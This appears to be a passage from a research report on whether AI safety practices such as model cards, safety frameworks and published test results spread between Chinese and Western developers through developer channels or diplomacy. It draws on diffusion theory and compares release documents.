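# Developer communities and the spread of AI safety practices between China and the West

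## The two developer ecosystems and the routes between them

Two groups of companies, one in China and the other in the United States and Europe, build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies compete and their governments are rivals, yet engineers on each side download the other side's models, read its papers and run many of the same tests. They could also copy each other's safety practices, which are the things a developer regularly does to find, reduce or disclose the harm a model could cause, such as testing before release whether the model would help someone build a weapon. These practices might spread between the two groups through everyday technical contact, agreements between governments, or some other route. Anyone who wants the other side's models to be safer has to decide which of these routes deserves the effort.

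### The developers

The nine leading companies on the Chinese side are those whose releases the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed in 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

| Company | Background | Main models | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing | Qwen | Mostly |
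| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Doubao, Seedance | Mostly not |
| Tencent | Owner of WeChat | Hunyuan | Often |
| Baidu | Search engine | Ernie | Some, since 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Start-up | DeepSeek V and R series | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up | Kimi | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Start-up | GLM | Mostly |
| MiniMax | Start-up | MiniMax | Mostly |
| StepFun | Start-up | Step | Mostly, after a closed start |

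The main Western developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Meta, xAI and, in France, Mistral. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. "Western" therefore mostly means American, and these companies differ in how much care they take over safety. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, graded nine companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI and Mistral failed. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- and DeepSeek failed.

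The clearest difference between the two groups is whether they publish their models' weights, as the last column of the table shows. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while users reach a closed model only through the developer's own app or paid online service. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, as Luong told a US congressional commission in *Two Loops* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their most capable models, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), although Google, like Meta and Nvidia, also releases open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

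Both halves of this picture have exceptions. ByteDance has kept its models largely proprietary (Fortune, 2026). In spring 2026, Alibaba and Z.ai each launched closed models because they needed the revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. But in August, Alibaba published the weights of a model from its top "Max" tier for the first time, according to Lv's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (2026). Baidu and StepFun began with closed models. StepFun turned to open release after DeepSeek's R1 model upset the industry in January 2025, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) attributes such turns partly to competitive pressure. Chinese firms evidently copy one another's release practices when the market rewards it.

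Open release changes which safety practices a company can use. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, block an account or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run and alter the model beyond the developer's control. According to IISD's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace. A Chinese company may lack a Western safeguard because the safeguard works only on closed models. Open release also lets outsiders run tests that the developer skipped or kept private. For example, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 when Z.ai had published no hacking results of its own.

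### What developers publish and share

A repository is an online library where developers post models, code and documentation for others to download. The most important one for AI models is Hugging Face, run by an American company of the same name. ModelScope, which Alibaba launched, serves a similar purpose in China.

A model's page in a repository is usually its model card, a document that describes the model's uses, tests and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a one- or two-page record with test results broken down by traits such as age, sex and skin type. They had in mind failures such as face recognition that worked badly on darker-skinned women, so their template covers bias and unsuitable uses far more than weapons or loss of human control.

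Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on model downloads. Developers therefore have a reason to write cards even if they have no interest in safety. A card that contains only performance scores and installation instructions follows the format but isn't a safety practice.

A system card is a longer release report, usually from a developer of closed models, that includes the results of safety tests. It can run to hundreds of pages.

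A model's licence sets the terms on which others may use it. A permissive licence, such as the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, allows almost any use, while a use-restriction licence forbids the harmful uses it lists. Chinese developers moved towards permissive licences in 2025, as Meinhardt and colleagues show by comparing successive releases from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, which lets developers compare models. Most benchmarks measure general ability in fields such as mathematics or programming, but some are safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do harm. Chinese organisations have built their own safety benchmarks. The SuperCLUE group published one in September 2023, and a state institute followed in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. Scores in both China and the West warrant some caution, since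 developers often report their own, and CAISI found that many leading models perform differently when someone else runs the test.

The most demanding of these documents is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as the point at which a model could help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company commits to testing its models against that threshold at set times. If a model comes close, the company protects the weights better against theft and adds safeguards for users. If those measures fall short, it halts release or even development. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*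 (2025). None was Chinese, though the list included firms from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu and MiniMax had agreed to publish one under a pledge made at a government summit in Seoul, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Western frameworks are themselves a modest standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found that a company combining the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to judge whether the company had kept them. This is the difficulty with adoption on paper, which means that a practice appears in a document, whether or not it changes how a company builds its models or how the models behave. For example, a Chinese company could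 publish a framework without running any new tests.

### The organisations that test and connect

Several organisations besides the developers appear repeatedly in the evidence. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and reports on Chinese developments for readers abroad. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds models and tests them for dangerous capabilities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, runs regular safety tests in which Chinese companies take part.

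The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the American government's main body for testing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, does similar work for the British government, including testing whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

### One word for safety and security

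English has separate words for "safety" and "security", so the British could swap one for the other, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, says in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that policy documents and industry papers sometimes leave the intended sense unclear. The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, a Chinese risk framework from 2024, has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle. Ding's newsletter avoids the problem by using "safety/security" throughout.

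The ambiguity matters because Chinese rules have centred on control of content. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship, examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity and social stability". Each company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month, and file its model with the regulator before a public launch. These rules affect how models answer. When China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock statements about government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen named some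 but also praised the government's own work.

Western debates about advanced AI have concentrated on two other dangers. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses a model to do serious harm, such as attacking a power grid or producing a pathogen. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that a model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A model could refuse every politically sensitive question and still give detailed help with a nerve agent, or the reverse.

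The same words can thus refer to different work, which is the central issue in a dispute over one Chinese pledge. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge that included red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model with hostile prompts to find its weaknesses. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, read the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of China Media Project objected that ten of the seventeen had helped draft the content standards, in which red-teaming means working through the question bank. Colville thought the companies probably understood their pledge in that sense.

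*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory test models both for outputs that the government considers damaging to the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. It adds that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. A single CAICT report, which Ding summarises in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, also covers both kinds of testing. In one test, CAICT and the company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new "content security risk". In another, CAICT measured how far hostile prompts raised a model's rate of harmful output. A reference to "safety testing" in a Chinese document is therefore weak evidence of a practice shared with the West unless the reader knows what the testers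 were looking for.

### The routes and the question

Safety practices could pass between the two groups by four routes. One is developer channels, which developers run or use themselves: repositories, model cards, licences, benchmarks, research papers and research conferences. Technology already moves through these channels in both directions. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama models, and Fortune reports that by 2026 Meta was training its Muse Spark model partly off Alibaba's Qwen. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published by the Communist Party's People's Daily Online, claims a wider influence, saying that DeepSeek's version of an efficient design called mixture-of-experts became a focus of work around the world. The claim is fair, though Mistral had used the design earlier. None of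 this shows that safety practices spread too, because someone who downloads a model gets its weights and licence but not the company's testing routine.

Official diplomacy consists of talks, declarations and agreements between governments, and the pledges that companies sign at government summits. Expert dialogue means unofficial meetings of scientists, policy specialists and company staff from both sides. The two are hard to separate in practice. China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes was founded in February 2025. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small circle of Chinese experts with foreign contacts, but they also credit a 2023 government summit in Britain with making AI safety respectable in Beijing. Company staff may hold back at expert meetings because, as Ding told Sixth Tone, people in industry worry that discussing their firm's safety problems will reveal its capabilities.

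Law is the fourth route, but it can also produce similar behaviour without any contact. If regulators in Beijing and California each require developers to assess risks, companies in both places will do so even if neither group has learned from the other. Legislators can also borrow from companies. A California statute now requires large developers to publish a framework of the kind that some of them had first written voluntarily.

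The question is whether developer channels have spread safety practices between Chinese and Western developers more than official diplomacy has. A practice counts as having spread only if developers on one side had it first and developers on the other adopted it because of contact between them, not because a law or a common problem led both sides to adopt it. Practices can spread in either direction, so a Western laboratory that adopted a Chinese safety benchmark would count as much as a Chinese laboratory that published a frontier safety framework.

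## Theories of how practices spread, and how to test them

Researchers in sociology, political science and marketing have long studied how a new practice passes from one person, company or country to another. Their theories differ on whether the persuader is a fellow engineer, a regulator, a government adviser, or a foreign scientist who has earned trust over the years. Each kind of persuader would leave different traces in the record of what AI developers do.

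### Why useful practices spread slowly

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) defines diffusion as a process in which people in a social system communicate an innovation through certain channels over time. The definition covers planned campaigns and spontaneous copying, so a government summit and a popular repository both count as channels.

The book opens with a failed campaign in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, where a health worker spent two years urging some 200 families to boil their drinking water. She visited 21 of the families between 15 and 25 times each, and a doctor gave public talks, but she persuaded only eleven families. The villagers associated boiled water with illness and thought healthy people shouldn't drink it. One woman boiled her water every morning, but only because she was sickly and custom required it, and she knew nothing about germs. A count of households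 that boiled their water would still have included her as a success. The dispute over what Chinese companies mean by red-teaming raises the same problem.

Strong evidence doesn't guarantee quick adoption either. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died of scurvy by the middle of the voyage. The British Navy adopted citrus juice in 1795, and the merchant fleet followed in 1865. Rogers points out that the Navy readily accepted new ships and guns during the same period. AI developers have a similar incentive to copy a more efficient model design sooner than a safety test, because the design improves their next product, while the benefit of the test is that an accident doesn't happen.

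Rogers says the speed of adoption depends partly on traits of the innovation: its advantage over what people already do, its fit with their values and habits, its simplicity, and whether they can try it cheaply and see the results. A model card has nearly all of these traits. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is expensive, needs specialists and often produces results that the company keeps private. Rogers's account therefore predicts that model cards would spread between China and the West quickly and dangerous-capability tests slowly, even if the two groups of developers were in close contact. It also predicts more copying within each group than between them, because people communicate best with those who resemble them. In Rogers's example, the health worker was middle class by village standards and had more success with women of similar standing.

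### Pressure, imitation and professional norms

Organisations also take up practices that do little for them. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field become similar. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell had watched students in colourful clothes hurry into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business dress.

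The article describes three ways that practices spread between organisations. The first is coercion, in which a body that the organisation depends on, often the state, demands the practice. The second is imitation, in which an organisation that is unsure what works copies one that looks successful. Nineteenth-century Japan, for example, studied the French army and police and the British navy and postal service before building its own. The third is professional norms, which spread when people with the same training carry the same standards from one employer to the next. All three can operate without any evidence that the practice makes the organisation more effective, because a company may gain enough from looking respectable. In this theory, it is therefore normal for a company to adopt a practice only on paper.

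Each of these processes should leave different evidence. Coercion should produce a burst of adoption around a legal deadline, in wording close to the regulator's. Imitation should follow commercial success, and it should be common in AI safety, where nobody is sure which measures work. Chinese companies may imitate a domestic rival as well as a foreign one, as StepFun's response to DeepSeek showed. Professional norms should spread a practice to companies that hire people who used it elsewhere. The processes can overlap. For example, a Chinese company might copy Anthropic's tests because it expects Beijing to require something similar.

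### Experts who advise governments

A practice can also reach companies through the state. Haas (1992) used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts whose advice carries authority in their field. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a set of practices they want governments to adopt.

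Expert communities gain influence when officials face a technical problem they don't understand, often after a crisis, and ask specialists to explain it. The explanation shapes what the officials think their country's interests are. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their views become routine policy. If experts in several countries hold the same beliefs, their governments may converge without one forcing the others. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes the international spread of nuclear arms control ideas largely to one such community in the United States, even though it consisted of several factions.

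Most AI developers don't form an epistemic community in this sense. Engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco may accept the same benchmarks as evidence while disagreeing about whether loss of control is a serious danger. The scientists who meet to discuss that danger come closer. If they matter most to how practices spread, a safety practice should appear in government documents before company ones, and earliest where those scientists hold official positions. The small circle of Chinese experts behind China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes fits this pattern so far.

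Haas accepts that the international balance of power limits what experts can achieve, and cites research in which informal ties between officials weakened as an issue became politically prominent, as AI now is. Cross found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that most research on epistemic communities had concentrated on scientists and on single cases. A single success can't show what would have happened without the experts, so Haas recommended comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not.

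### How nuclear rivals shared safety technology

Rivals have helped each other with nuclear safety before. The United States had a selfish reason to help, since an accidental or unauthorised launch by a rival could kill Americans. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China and Russia from the 1990s, and Pakistan around the turn of the century.

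The best-known device in this history is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. American officials could help the Soviet Union by revealing the general idea, because Soviet engineers could design their own locks. After the Cold War, cooperation with Russia extended to systems for guarding nuclear material and drew on trust between scientists at the two countries' weapons laboratories. The United States had weaker ties of this kind with China and Pakistan, and it shared much less with them.

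Ding argues that how a safeguard spreads depends on how complex the technology is. A simple safeguard can spread as an idea, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working together and cannot easily write down. Passing on that knowledge takes detailed conversations that may expose secrets, so political will at the top is not enough unless the technical staff also trust each other.

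The Chinese case shows how easily such trust can break down. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. Contacts between weapons laboratories grew in the 1990s but collapsed at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Relations later recovered enough for the two countries to open a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, strategic competition had derailed official contact on nuclear security by July 2026. Experts from both sides still met at the centre that month.

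Applied to AI, Ding's finding suggests that how a safety practice spreads depends on its complexity. A developer can copy a model card template or a list of dangerous capabilities from a web page. But a convincing test of whether a model can help with biological weapons requires biologists, skill in drawing out everything the model can do, and judgement in reading the results. A published score conveys little of that expertise. Simpler practices should therefore spread through public developer channels, while more complex ones should appear mainly where people have worked together.

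The comparison is limited because nuclear weapons laboratories were secret and worked for governments, whereas many AI companies publish their methods and compete for the same customers, which should make copying easier. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns, based on the history of the coded locks, that safety help may also improve a rival's models. China is also not generally slow to learn about safety. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that has funded Ding's work, quotes him on the country's "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power.

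### Separating pressure from imitation with a formula

Marketing researchers have a compact way to describe adoption that results partly from outside pressure and partly from imitation. Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) tested it on eleven kinds of household goods. The basic assumption is that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. In the version that *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* gives, a person who has not yet adopted does so at the rate p + qF. Multiplying by the share of people still to adopt gives:

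new adopters per period = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share that has already adopted, and p is the strength of influences that don't depend on earlier adopters, which *The Bass Model* calls external influence. For a safety practice, these would include law and diplomacy. The number q is the strength of imitation.

Suppose that p is 0.03, q is 0.38, and a tenth of companies have adopted. These values are invented, but p and q lie within the ranges that *Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports for ordinary products. Imitation contributes 0.38 × 0.10, or 0.038. Adding p gives 0.068, and multiplying by 0.90, the share of companies that have not yet adopted, gives 0.061. About 6% of all companies therefore adopt in the next period, bringing the total to roughly 16%. Imitation accounts for a little over half of the new adoptions, and its share grows with each period. Adoption speeds up until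 about 46% of companies have adopted, then slows because fewer remain.

Measuring p and q for a safety practice would largely show whether imitation does more than law and diplomacy. The nine leading Chinese companies are too few for these measurements. Six percent of nine companies is about half a company, and *Compartmental limit of discrete Bass models on networks* (2022) explains that the formula describes a very large population.

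A version that follows individual adopters treats the gaps between adoptions as random. From the formula in Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, once k of the nine companies have adopted, the average wait for the next one is:

1 / [(9 − k)(p + qk/9)]

Before the first adoption there is nobody to imitate, so the wait for it depends only on p. If p is 0.03, the wait averages 3.7 periods, but by chance it would be shorter than one period about 24% of the time and longer than seven about 15% of the time. Only one such wait can be observed, and it is the best evidence about p that anyone will get.

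Baek and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum error for any unbiased estimate. If all nine companies adopt on exactly known dates, the bound gives a standard error of about 0.03 for p and 0.18 for q, using the invented values above. The usual 95% range would run from zero to about 0.09 for p, and from about 0.03 to 0.73 for q. Such data could not rule out that law and diplomacy had no effect, or that imitation had almost none. Reducing the standard error for q to 0.05 would take roughly 140 companies.

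The real data are even poorer, because by the end of 2025 there were no adoption dates to analyse for Chinese frontier safety frameworks. Baek and colleagues found that even in large populations, an analyst cannot estimate early on how many members will eventually adopt, although the rate of imitation is easier to estimate.

Even with data on more companies, p and q would be ambiguous. A company that starts testing because its own model alarmed its engineers would raise p, just as a company obeying a law would. And if regulators tend to require a practice once most companies follow it, some of the law's effect will look like imitation and raise q.

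### Similar behaviour without influence

If a Chinese developer introduces a safety test a year after an American developer did, it may be following the American example. Or both may have responded independently to the same danger, the same large customer's request for evidence of safety, or a new law in a market where both sell. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this problem environmental confounding. It arises because parties with ties to each other often share surroundings that affect them both.

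Similarity between the parties can also be mistaken for influence. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this with two hypothetical friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump. Alternatively, they may have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they met at a club for thrill-seekers. The bridge may also be collapsing under them. Restraining Joey protects Ian only if Ian jumps because of Joey's example. Similarly, more contact between laboratories will spread safety practices only if contact caused the earlier spread.

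Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when the similarity is hidden, observation alone cannot separate it from influence without strong assumptions. For example, the founders of two laboratories may both worry about catastrophic risk, but outsiders cannot measure that worry. It leads the laboratories to talk to each other and to test their models, one a little sooner than the other. Anyone who knows what the earlier laboratory did can then predict what the later one will do, even if neither influenced the other, so knowing the order of events isn't enough to show influence.

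The direction of a tie is not enough to prove influence, although some researchers had hoped it would help. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so a stronger statistical link in that direction would seem to prove it. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which a hidden trait shaped friendships and behaviour and nobody influenced anybody. The link was still stronger in that direction in about 77% of 5,000 runs, where chance alone would give about half. Likewise, if Chinese developers cite American ones more than the reverse, that doesn't prove that any practice they share came from America.

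The effects of copying can also be mistaken for the effects of a fixed trait. In another of their simulations, people simply copied their neighbours' choices at random. Because similar people were more often neighbours, the choices came to correlate with a fixed personal trait that had no effect on them. A difference between Chinese and Western developers, such as how often they publish weights, could likewise arise partly because companies copy those nearest to them, and need not reflect the two political systems.

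Shalizi and Thomas suggest some approaches, such as measuring the hidden trait or comparing against a third party that is equally similar but could not have had any influence. They argue that whether these work depends more on knowledge of the subject than on statistical technique. With so few AI developers, getting that knowledge means reconstructing individual decisions from documents and dates.

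### Four checks

Four questions help to narrow down the explanations for any one practice. The simplest is whether the practice appeared after the contact that supposedly caused it. An earlier date rules out that explanation, but a later date does not prove it, for the reasons that Shalizi and Thomas give. The dates can also be misleading, because companies can revise a model card after release or sign a summit pledge to do something they had already planned.

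The next test is whether the wording or method matches a particular source. Two laboratories that worry about pathogens may each decide to test for them, but they are unlikely to arrive separately at the same unusual threshold, the same list of categories in the same order, or the same mistake. An explicit citation is stronger evidence. A close match can mislead if both laboratories borrowed from a third document, such as a government standard. Researchers could try this comparison on two recent decisions, DeepSeek's risk policy and Z.ai's staged release.

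One way to test whether contact spread a practice is to check whether companies without that contact adopted it too. If they did, a shared risk, customer or law becomes a more likely explanation. Government pledges are fairly easy to test this way because they have lists of signatories. Z.ai signed the Seoul pledge and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, yet none of the three had a known safety framework by mid-2026, so the pledge had made no visible difference on this point. Developer channels are harder to test because almost every company can read the same papers and download the same models. For these channels, it is more useful to compare companies with closer and looser ties, such as those that have and have not hired staff from a foreign laboratory.

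The final check is whether a company keeps up the practice when it becomes burdensome. A company can publish a policy in an afternoon, but a serious test may delay a profitable launch or reveal a fault that takes weeks to correct. A company that continues anyway has changed how it works, while one that quietly stops probably adopted the practice for appearances. This check is better at separating real adoption from adoption on paper than at identifying the cause, because a law can keep a practice going whatever first inspired it.

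## Release documents compared

Rogers's theory predicts that a practice as visible as the model card, and one that takes so little effort, will spread fast, and it has. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek write cards, as do Meta, Google, Mistral and OpenAI.

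The card reached both groups through the developer platform Hugging Face, which adopted the format after Mitchell and colleagues moved there from Google, as Chae and colleagues recount. This is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by professional norms, since people took a practice with them to a new employer. Hugging Face shows the same template to everyone who uploads a model, whether they are in Hangzhou or Paris. But the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and developers often write little in them.

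### What the cards contain

To find out how much safety information the cards hold, Chae and colleagues searched them for words associated with twelve kinds of risk, taken from guidance on generative AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Words related to information security appeared in 288 cards, words related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 256, and words related to harmful bias in 183. The paper reports "safety-specific fields" in 376 cards, or 75.2%.

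It would be remarkable if half of the most popular open-weight models came with a discussion of weapons of mass destruction. The keyword list offers a duller explanation. The weapons category includes every word that begins with "capabilit", and the security category includes "capabilities". A card that advertises a model's "strong coding capabilities" therefore counts under both, which may be why these two categories came out on top. Other everyday words cause similar trouble:

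| Keyword | Risk category | Innocent meaning in a model card |
|---|---|---|
| environment | Environmental impacts | The software set-up needed to run the model |
| synthetic | Obscene or abusive content | Training data that another model generated |
| availability | Information security | Where users can get the model |
| interact | Human-AI relations | Any use of a chatbot |
| bias | Harmful bias | An ordinary component of a neural network |

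The last of these is a risk with Alibaba's models. Its cards for the Qwen2.5 series list "Attention QKV bias", a term unrelated to discrimination, among the features of the architecture.

The list also omits "safety", "refusal", "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) and "red-teaming". A card could report how often a model refuses dangerous requests and match only "dangerous". All the keywords are English, so a safety section in Chinese would add no matches. The search also doesn't cover documents outside the card. For example, OpenAI's Hugging Face page for its gpt-oss models links to a separate report that contains the safety results.

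Even a correct match doesn't show whether a safety section reports a test or only gives a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often warn in general terms that a model may produce harmful content, but seldom explain what the developer tested, how the model failed, or what kind of attack made it fail. Someone deciding whether to build a product on the model learns almost nothing from such a warning.

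The comparison between developers is more useful than the totals, because most of these errors affect every developer's cards. Meta's and Google's cards contained the most keywords, while most of Alibaba's Qwen cards contained few. Part of this gap may only reflect length, since longer cards contain more words of every kind. The other developers don't divide neatly by country. DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss all had some sparse cards and some fuller ones, so knowing only that a model is Chinese is a poor guide to how much information about risk its card contains.

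Popularity was an even worse guide. Chae and colleagues tried to predict the number of keywords in a card from the model's downloads, using curves of several shapes, and measured the fit with R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error when predicting from downloads) / (squared error when always guessing the average)

The R² was below 0.01, on a scale where 0 means that downloads didn't help predict the count at all and 1 means that they predicted it perfectly. Even at 0.01, knowing a model's downloads would reduce the typical error by only about 0.5%.

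They also used software to convert each card's text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similarly worded cards, and then sorted the cards into groups. Several groups corresponded to individual developers. This is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem, because a company's cards repeat its name, product descriptions and installation instructions. A company's cards would resemble one another even if every company wrote the same safety section.

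Nearly all of the 500 models already had a card, so these findings do not necessarily contradict *What's documented in AI?*, which found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Users may favor models that have a card but ignore what the card reports about risk. If so, developers have little commercial reason to fill in the optional sections, and whether they do will depend on each company's habits. Developers seem to have adopted the template's headings much more widely than its safety content.

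Counts of safety documentation can depend a lot on what developers habitually put in their model cards. An acceptable use policy lists what a developer forbids people to do with a model. Chae and colleagues found one mentioned in only 106 cards, or 21.2% of their sample. Alibaba's policy for Qwen has much the same prohibitions as Meta's and Google's, including harm to others, lawbreaking and deception. But Alibaba doesn't mention it in the Qwen cards, so the researchers didn't count it. If Alibaba added a line mentioning the policy to the cards of the 96 Qwen models in the sample (19.2%), the total would rise to 202, or about 40%.

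### How often Chinese companies publish test results

Looking for test results is a stricter way to judge release documents than reading their wording. SemiAnalysis did this in October 2026 for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, it looked for specific published results, tied to a particular version of a model, on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. The figures below combine Antipov's account with China Economic Review's.

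| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result tied to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result that appeared only after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No published safety result | 813 | 94.9% |

The categories don't add up perfectly. Nine results at launch and 16 later ones make 25, which leaves six of the 31 without a stated date. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813. The companies behind them may have published something about safety that SemiAnalysis could not match to a particular model.

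The late results appeared a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. A six-week delay matters most for an open-weight model, which thousands of people may have copied by then. A company that publishes late may still have finished its tests before launch. Western developers publish late too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

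Of the nine documents ready at launch, four covered behavioural safety, or how a model responds to users. Antipov reports that only three documents included tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. At least two of the nine therefore covered neither behavioural safety nor these risks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, came closest to having a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities.

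These figures cover only published results, and companies may have run tests they kept private. Many of the 813 releases without a published result probably went through at least a content test, given the internet regulator's filing rules and CAICT's regular tests. It is much harder to guess whether the companies also privately tested if their models could help with weapons. No Chinese rule requires them to, according to Antipov.

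A bigger problem is that the 857 models counted as releases must include many smaller or specialised versions, which a developer might reasonably cover with a single test of the main model. The total works out at about 95 models per company, or one every three weeks for nearly six years, and no company produces a new flagship that often.

The share of models with a published safety result could be much higher if only flagship models were counted. Suppose, for illustration, that each company had launched ten major models, 90 in all, and that every published result belonged to one of them. The share with a result would rise from 3.6% to 34%, but the share with a result at launch would still be only 10%, even on these generous assumptions. The finding that Chinese companies rarely publish safety results in time for a launch is therefore more robust than the 3.6% figure.

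There is also some direct evidence that small, obscure models don't explain everything. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, include many of the most capable recent systems. Antipov calls them the most noticeable gap, because 93% had no published result. That is only slightly lower than the 94.9% for all releases. If companies documented their advanced models well and neglected only the minor ones, the figure for reasoning models should have been much lower.

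A single percentage for the whole period also hides changes over time. The earliest models in the sample date from before ChatGPT, when safety results were less common everywhere. A company that published no safety results until 2025 and then tested every flagship model would still have a poor average. The single percentage also hides differences between the nine companies, since it would not show whether one developer was careful and the other eight were careless.

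The count also doesn't show how far China lags behind the West, because SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies. A Western count under the same rules would include the many small open-weight models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, so comparing the Chinese 3.6% with an assumed Western figure of 100% would be misleading. The Western figure would probably still be higher than China's, because OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish system cards for their main models.

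### Transparency scores and safety grades

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores Chinese and Western companies on the same scale. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models check how many of 100 items a company discloses about its leading model, including its training data, computing power, safety tests and use by customers. The December 2025 edition covered thirteen companies and was the first to include Alibaba and DeepSeek.

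DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, an average of 29. The six main Western developers did little better:

| Company | Transparency score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
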